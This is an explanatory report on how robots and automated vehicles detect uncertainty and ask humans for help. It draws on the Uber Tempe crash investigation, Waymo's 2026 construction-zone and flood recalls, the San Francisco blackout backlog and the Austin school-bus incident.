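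Some methods update their uncertainty estimates while the robot is in use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) does this using human feedback, so the robot asks more often when the expert's behaviour changes. This helps only if the feedback arrives before a serious mistake.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate the threshold for asking for help against failure of the whole task. Their detector estimates how much the model's next movement differs from an expert's, and the robot asks the expert when the estimate exceeds the threshold. Because a large difference at one moment may be harmless and a small one may ruin the task, they run all the calibration tasks from start to finish with each candidate threshold and count the failures.

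A threshold passes only if it leads to so few failures on the calibration tasks that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were the highest the user accepts. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 10 percent and wants 90 percent confidence. With ten candidate thresholds and 100 calibration tasks, a threshold passes only if it leads to at most three failures. Among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the fewest requests for help.

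Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a similar system that never asked for help. Some improvement was to be expected because the expert supplied the right movements. The more informative result is that the robot met its target in most, but not all, settings.

### Whether the help is worth having

Asking for help is worthwhile only if the helper can do better than the robot. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) connects a vision-language-action model, π0.5, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that takes the place of the human helper. A small detector triggers a call to Astra when at least four of its last five scores cross a threshold, or when one score is very high.

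The combination succeeded in 195 of 200 simulated trials, compared with 191 for π0.5 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The detector called on Astra for help in 61 trials. Astra immediately returned control in 48 of them and moved the robot in the other 13. All 139 trials without a call succeeded, so the detector missed no failures. All five failures happened in trials where Astra had moved the robot, which suggests that the weak point was Astra's help rather than the detector.

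Many of the calls for help were unnecessary. Sun and colleagues restarted π0.5 from the situations in which the detector had first called for help and let it continue alone. It succeeded in 78 percent of attempts, and in 96 percent on one set of easy tasks. The calls also slowed the robot from 8.25 actions per second to 2.58 on average.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to take the value of help into account. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot and checked images of objects it had detected as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts, and another used fixed rules, such as sending an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, a learned policy tended to send alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a human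 was likely to help.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by human help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Even when the fixed rules correctly detected that the robot was stuck, an alert could waste the supervisor's time if the supervisor couldn't free the robot or it was about to free itself. Participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, even though the learned policy's alerts interrupted them less and more often led to progress. The learned policy has no statistical guarantee, and the participants were mostly novices who were tested on a single kind of task.

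## Cars that did not recognise trouble: Tempe in 2018 and freeway construction zones in 2026

A robot asks for help only when something indicates that it needs it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it did not warn the person in the driver's seat until 0.2 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs those seconds from the car's data.

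Waymo, a sister company of Google, had a related problem in 2026, when its driverless taxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway ramps and lanes.

### A domain check that the car passed

The Uber car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. It drove itself on a mapped loop of 11.2 miles. An employee, called the vehicle operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

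The software issued takeover requests by sounding an alert before the car left the mapped area and when a sensor or another part of the system failed. The operator received one about 19 minutes before the crash and responded promptly, taking control three seconds later. She switched the automation back on after another ten seconds.

None of those triggers applied as the car approached Herzberg. It was on its mapped route, the road was dry, and Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph. The system reported no faults. A problem with data recording could have set off an alert, but a person in the road could have done so only if the software predicted a collision.

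Uber had defined the car's operational domain by roads, speeds and weather. The definition left out other limits of the software, including one in how it handled people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and their training prepared them for it.

### Five seconds of changing labels

The software predicted an object's path partly from its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as stationary.

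| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
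| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency but holds back |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software had some earlier positions, but they contained little information because a person walking at an ordinary pace moves only about 40 centimetres sideways in 0.3 seconds.

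Even if the software had correctly classified the person as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that they would cross, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The changing labels were a sign that the software could not tell what was ahead. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down or alert the operator when the labels kept changing, much as KnowNo makes a robot ask for help when two options remain plausible. Labels probably change often for harmless objects too, so this rule would have raised false alarms, which Uber was already trying to reduce.

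### One second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. So if preventing a collision would take unusually hard or abrupt braking, the software delayed braking for one second, which was called action suppression. During that second, the software could verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

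Even with an alert, one second would have been too short for most people, since drivers need more than two seconds on average to take over, even in urgent situations.

If the hazard was still there after the delay and braking within Uber's limits could prevent the crash, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the crash, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to make the impact less severe.

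Judging by the car's data, the one-second delay seems to have mattered less to the crash than the wrong predictions before it. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, but Uber limited braking to 7. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under both limits, braking immediately would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 35. With the looser limit on build-up that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit at about 23 mph, which is much less dangerous for a pedestrian.

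The software had tracked Herzberg for the previous 4.4 seconds without predicting a collision. For much of that time, gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show, and she looked down in that direction for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked afterwards.

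The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Two seconds would be barely enough for many drivers, but even a late response could have made the impact less severe.

The operator was streaming a show, which is more than a lapse of attention, but Uber had also given her a task that people do badly. People become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable, an effect known as automation complacency. She had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, but it then combined their jobs so that it could run more cars.

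Uber also had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. When they did, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

Volvo had fitted the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and could have served as an external check on Uber's automation. These systems switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

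Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

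### What the NTSB blamed and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

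The investigators accepted that a short delay for action suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development. They objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, especially after Uber had disabled Volvo's system without replacing all its functions.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

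| | March 2018 | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in an emergency | after a one-second delay | immediate |
| A crash that braking can't prevent | an alert and gradual slowing | the hardest braking allowed |
| Earlier positions when an object's class changes | discarded | kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | no assigned goal | may be crossing |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | off | on |
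| Employees in the car | one | two |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also added a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

In a simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber knew by then what had gone wrong, so the simulation shows that Uber fixed this fault but is little evidence about others. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That too is limited evidence, because a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has to brake hard less often.

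### Thirteen closed ramps and lanes

Waymo's taxis are Level 4 vehicles, so the people on board are not a backup if the car fails to recognise a problem.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and entered a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

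NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records these 13 entries. There may have been more, because Waymo decided on the May restriction after considering "these and other events". The recall covered 3,871 cars, all owned by Waymo. The remedy included a software update, and a recall of this kind doesn't require a workshop visit.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These are separate problems, since a car that recognises the cones could still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

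The updated software addressed both. It recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also used advance information to keep cars away from planned construction zones and made more remote assistance available if a car entered one anyway. Cars began to receive the update on 16 June, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

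### The autumn incidents and the freeway ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, however, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

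KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places that closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the same week, another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police drive ahead of traffic to slow it. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", because workers and equipment were present. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

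Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country too. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. The interim remedy removes freeways from the cars' operational domain. A second recall filed that day concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Some cars had stopped for police hand signals but had not stayed stopped, a fault Waymo had already fixed with software.

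Most of the reported entries happened in clusters. Of the 24 in spring and autumn, 15 fell on three days, and the last three were at a single closure. Human drivers also miss closure signs, but for different reasons and usually one at a time. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so one misleading arrangement of cones can affect every Waymo car that passes. The first entry could also be used to warn the rest of the fleet, if somebody notices it quickly.

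### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo's overall record is much better than human drivers'. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians was a twelfth of the human rate, according to a company statement in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

The freeway incidents don't contradict those figures. None of the 11 entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in crash statistics. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle one uncommon situation badly, because that situation contributes little to the average. The DMV acted on the danger to workers without waiting for a crash, which is reasonable when a failure has returned after a fix.

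If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban also makes some trips more dangerous, because people now make them in ordinary cars. Whether that added danger outweighs the risk to construction workers depends on the crash rate on freeways alone, but the overall figures combine freeways with city streets.

### The flooded road that a car detected

Another Waymo recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026 in which the car did detect the hazard. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads.

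Slowing down was a compromise that suited neither shallow nor deep water. The car could have driven carefully through shallow water, but only stopping or turning back would have helped if the water was deep. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, though, and most wet patches are harmless.

Waymo first limited where and when its cars could drive. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It planned a permanent remedy for later. The autumn freeway recall also began with a limit on where the cars could drive, although a much broader one, and Waymo's first step in May was a restriction too.

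These restrictions help because the car no longer has to interpret the hazard correctly. A car that stays off a road during heavy rain doesn't need to estimate how deep the water is.

### Why the same perception can't reliably check its own boundary

A driverless car's domain is the set of conditions in which it should be driving. A closed lane is outside that domain, so recognising the closure is part of checking whether the car is within it. The car can easily check some parts of its domain without perception, using a clock for a daylight rule or a map to tell whether a road is a freeway.

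The car needs to recognise the cones both to steer and to establish that it has reached the edge of its domain. If it fails to recognise them, it can do neither, and it drives into the lane with nothing to trigger a stop, a slowdown or a request for remote assistance. The software registers no problem, just as the Uber car's system reported no fault in Tempe.

Having the same system check again helps somewhat. Once inside a construction zone, the car may detect workers, machinery and more cones, which is presumably why Waymo's June update included slowing down at that point. But by then the car is already among the workers, and whatever made the first cones hard to recognise may also affect the next ones.

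Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 closed lanes and its perception system misses 2 percent of them. The numbers here are invented to illustrate how much depends on whether a second check fails for the same reasons.

| Second check | Missed closures it catches | Cars that enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| A second look with the same perception | 5 of 20 | 15 |
| A list of closures that is 90 percent complete | 18 of 20 | 2 |
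| The same list, if unlisted closures tend to be badly marked | 10 of 20 | 10 |

The list does much better than the second look, even though it leaves out a tenth of all closures, because cameras and lists normally fail for different reasons. The last row shows how that advantage can shrink. A crew that closes a lane in a hurry after a crash may put out too few cones and have no time to report the closure. The list and the cameras then both fail, although they share no parts. This is a common-cause fault, like the ice on flight 447, but here the cause is how people closed the road.

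Recognising the boundary is also not enough if the software can trade it off against other goals. In the Bay Area in May, the weight the software gave to other hazards may be why cars drove between the cones. Crossing a line of cones is sometimes the right thing to do, for instance to avoid a lorry that has stopped suddenly, so a rule that allows it in an emergency might be more workable than a complete ban. The crossing itself would then trigger the car to slow down and contact a human. To make that request, the car would only need to detect that it had left its planned lane, even if it had not recognised the construction zone.

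### What maps, closure data and weather limits add and miss

Maps are most useful for things that stay the same. Uber's software compared what its sensors detected with a detailed map and could engage only on mapped routes, but the map had no information about who would be crossing that evening. Construction zones are a particular problem for maps because, as Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, lanes, cones and signs can change quickly.

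Data on planned closures can fill part of that gap. All six Phoenix incidents involved construction zones planned in advance, so a complete and timely list could have kept the cars away from those ramps. The list has to be accurate about lanes and hours as well as roads. A car that relies on it will be wrong if a crew starts an hour early or closes the left lane instead of the listed right lane. No such list can cover police traffic breaks, because they begin without notice and move along the road.

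A weather limit covers a whole area, so it will keep cars off many roads that turn out to be dry. It also won't keep them away from a flood caused by a burst water main on a sunny day. Needless restrictions lose a taxi company fares and inconvenience its passengers, so the company has a reason to narrow the limits over time. Each time it does, the fleet again depends more on the cars' own perception.

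Excluding freeways from the domain altogether is the least precise of these limits and the easiest to enforce. The car needs only a map that distinguishes freeways from other roads, and the placement of cones does not affect that. The restriction does not address roadworks on city streets, where the cars must still recognise closures themselves, though usually at lower speeds. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

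## Waymo's remote assistance in a blackout and at a school bus

A Waymo car can send a question to a person when it detects uncertainty, so a car that fails to recognise a closed lane has no trigger for a request. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests that the answers came late and stationary cars blocked streets. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a car sent a question about a school bus, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus while children were boarding.

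### How the car asks and the agent answers

Waymo's remote assistance agents do not watch cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car sends a request for specific information, an agent replies with advice, and the driving system uses or rejects it.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

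A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, much less than a person needs to look at a street and decide. These figures exclude any wait for a free agent.

A remote agent who has not followed the trip also has to work out the scene from scratch. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when they took over a process they had not been controlling. Working out the scene is easier when the car is stationary, because the agent can take a few extra seconds.

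Waymo's remote agents may only advise its cars, with one exception. Its US-based event response team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Tesla goes further by letting its operators take control from a distance and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on companies' replies to the Massachusetts senator's questions. This is remote driving, in which transmission delays matter much more. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough to hit someone who steps off a kerb. Tesla gave the senator no figures for its delays.

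### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The power cut on 20 December followed a substation fire and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

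Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) added records from the city's transport, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
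| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and works to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports about driverless cars |

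Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the cars from the rest, 63 in all according to SFCTA's summary of a later City Hall hearing.

Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it got. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to give the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Waymo published the figure three weeks later.

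City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked public transport in seven of them, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. They were already handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual that day.

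The city's count is probably too low, because staff gave priority to the emergency and often didn't record problems with cars. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. But some of the disruption would have happened without Waymo, and the city says it cannot cleanly separate that from the disruption Waymo caused.

### How questions pile up

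In the first days, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network linking cars to agents (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). Waymo later attributed the problem to a backlog, which fits the evidence better because nearly all the cars eventually drove on. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

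Waymo has not published how many questions its cars sent or how long agents took to answer them. The example below uses the 70 agents on duty in February 2026, but its other numbers are invented. If each question takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 a minute. If 200 new questions arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Questions received | Questions answered | Backlog | Wait for a new question |
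|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

The delay also outlasts the surge. If new questions drop to 100 a minute after ten minutes, agents reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, although the cars also still had to drive through dark intersections to get off the streets.

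A real backlog can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another question. If 800 cars are in the area and each sends a question after every four minutes of driving, agents would receive 200 questions a minute at first, but fewer as cars stop. The rate would settle at the 140 a minute that agents can answer, with 560 cars driving and 240 waiting. So 30 percent of the cars would be standing still at any moment, even though 30 more agents would have been enough to keep up with the surge.

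Cars that block one another make this worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis pictured that evening were blocking other robotaxis. If a remote agent answers a request from a car stuck behind another, the car still can't move until someone frees the one in front. Smith had seen weak systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that they could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would.

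### Why spare agents were not enough

A company with plenty of remote assistance agents for ordinary days can have far too few for a blackout. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars independently has a 1 percent chance of sending a question in any half-minute. An average of 30 questions would arrive per half-minute, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. More than 70 would arrive in the same half-minute less than once a century.

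That calculation depends on the questions being independent, which is roughly true when one car meets a badly parked van and another meets a burst water main across town. In a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same problem at once. The 800 cars in the example send 100 questions in the first half-minute, on top of those from the rest of the fleet. The power cut is a common cause, like the ice that blocked all three airspeed probes on flight 447, and backup capacity planned for separate failures doesn't protect against it.

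Hiring more agents would help, but the number needed grows with the size of the event. In the example, 100 agents could keep up with 200 questions a minute, so a blackout that affected twice as many cars would need 200 agents. Most of them would have little to do on other days. At the hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies. On-call staff could do this more cheaply if they could start within minutes. Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began.

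The blackout also weakened the other safeguards. Waymo's facilities lost power, and congestion slows anyone who has to retrieve a car. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline, so first responders had trouble reaching the company while its cars were in their way.

### What a car does while it waits

Waiting for confirmation at a dark signal does little harm if the answer comes within seconds, but after several minutes the stationary car becomes a hazard. A good rule for when to ask therefore has to depend on how long the answer will take. KnowNo, the method for deciding when a robot should ask which of two bowls a person means, doesn't need to include this delay, because the robot can wait in a kitchen without blocking emergency vehicles.

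Some companies limit how long a vehicle waits for remote help. According to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), an Aurora driverless truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds. Several companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles are designed to reach a minimal risk condition if they can't communicate with an agent in time. This would be harder in San Francisco than on a freeway with a shoulder, since a car already stopped at a crowded intersection may have nowhere to pull over.

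Smith argues that this behaviour affects whether a car counts as Level 4, which requires it to reach a safe stop by itself. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 the more appropriate label. He has been pushing SAE International to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition, which would exclude some of the stops seen that evening.

### One decision for the whole area

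Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to its cars. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained at the hearing that a car that reaches a dark traffic light in such a region doesn't need to contact remote assistance (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

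This replaces hundreds of separate confirmations with one decision about the area. It seems better than adding staff, because the agents would have given nearly every car the same answer. Outage data also corroborates a car's cameras when they detect no light. But a single error now affects many cars. If a light still works inside the marked area and a car mistakes it for a dark one, no agent will catch the mistake.

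The remedy also works only for blackouts. An earthquake could damage roads, cut mobile service and start fires at the same time, and the cars would send different requests for help with each. SFMTA therefore asked state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with local agencies. It noted that the hotline had already failed to produce an effective response during an emergency activation in June 2025, six months before the blackout.

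Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

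NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" while three other vehicles passed the bus. After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

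These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's mistake. Two possibilities raised by Senator Markey's staff seem unlikely. The first is that the agent had no US driving licence, but this agent was in Michigan, and the licence problem the staff identified at Waymo concerns its overseas agents. The second is that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds makes little difference when the lights flash for as long as the children are boarding. An unclear picture or a hasty reading of it would be a simpler explanation, but the NTSB has published no evidence for either.

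The car acted correctly until a remote agent answered its request for help, and the answer led it to commit a violation. Nobody knows how often remote agents' answers prevent violations. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning.

### Can a car reject a wrong answer?

The companies in Senator Markey's inquiry all claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions when appropriate. Aurora wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Amazon's Zoox gave the strongest assurance, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

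Such claims are plausible for advice about where to drive. If a remote agent suggests a path through a parked lorry, the car can reject it because its sensors already detect the lorry.

In Austin, by contrast, the car sent its question because it had not determined whether the signals were active, so it had little to check the answer against. Suppose it estimated a 60 percent chance that they were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", that chance falls to about 3 percent, so following the answer looks sensible. If the car had started at 95 percent, the chance would still be about 28 percent after a "No", and it should stay where it is, though a car with that estimate might not have sent the question.

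Even 3 percent may be too much when children could be crossing. The wait would also be short, because the bus will soon pull in its stop arms and leave. Waymo could require stronger evidence to pass a possible school bus than to stay behind one, for example by asking a second agent. That would catch careless mistakes, but two people looking at the same poor image might both get it wrong.

A car can also reject advice it should accept. Smith raised the possibility that, in the blackout, the cars had rejected all of the agents' suggestions. Waymo's account doesn't support that, but any system that can overrule the help it asks for runs this risk. The companies' assurances would be easier to judge if they published how often their cars reject advice and how often those rejections are correct.

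The Austin incident shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often. The car may still have been able to avoid a collision, since it continues to detect pedestrians even when it follows a wrong answer about the bus. That ability would support a narrower claim than the companies made, because passing the bus was illegal and dangerous whether or not a child was in the road.

### A software fix that came before the wrong answer

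Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. After a software update in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 citations linked to this behaviour. Waymo finished correcting it on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars.

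The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for an active school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. This presumably works only if the car has determined that the bus's signals are active, and on East Oltorf Street the remote agent told it that they were not.

NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

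NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how many involved a remote agent's answer. Its query does not mean that it has found a defect. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026 in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

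Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 and published his findings on 31 March. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles use remote help.

Aurora replied only that the frequency varies and that it was confident in its procedures. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that figures from different companies could mislead because nobody has standardised them. The lack of a standard is a fair objection to ranking companies, since one may count every confirmation at a dark traffic light while another counts only the cases in which its car is stuck. But it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish its own figures over time along with its definition.

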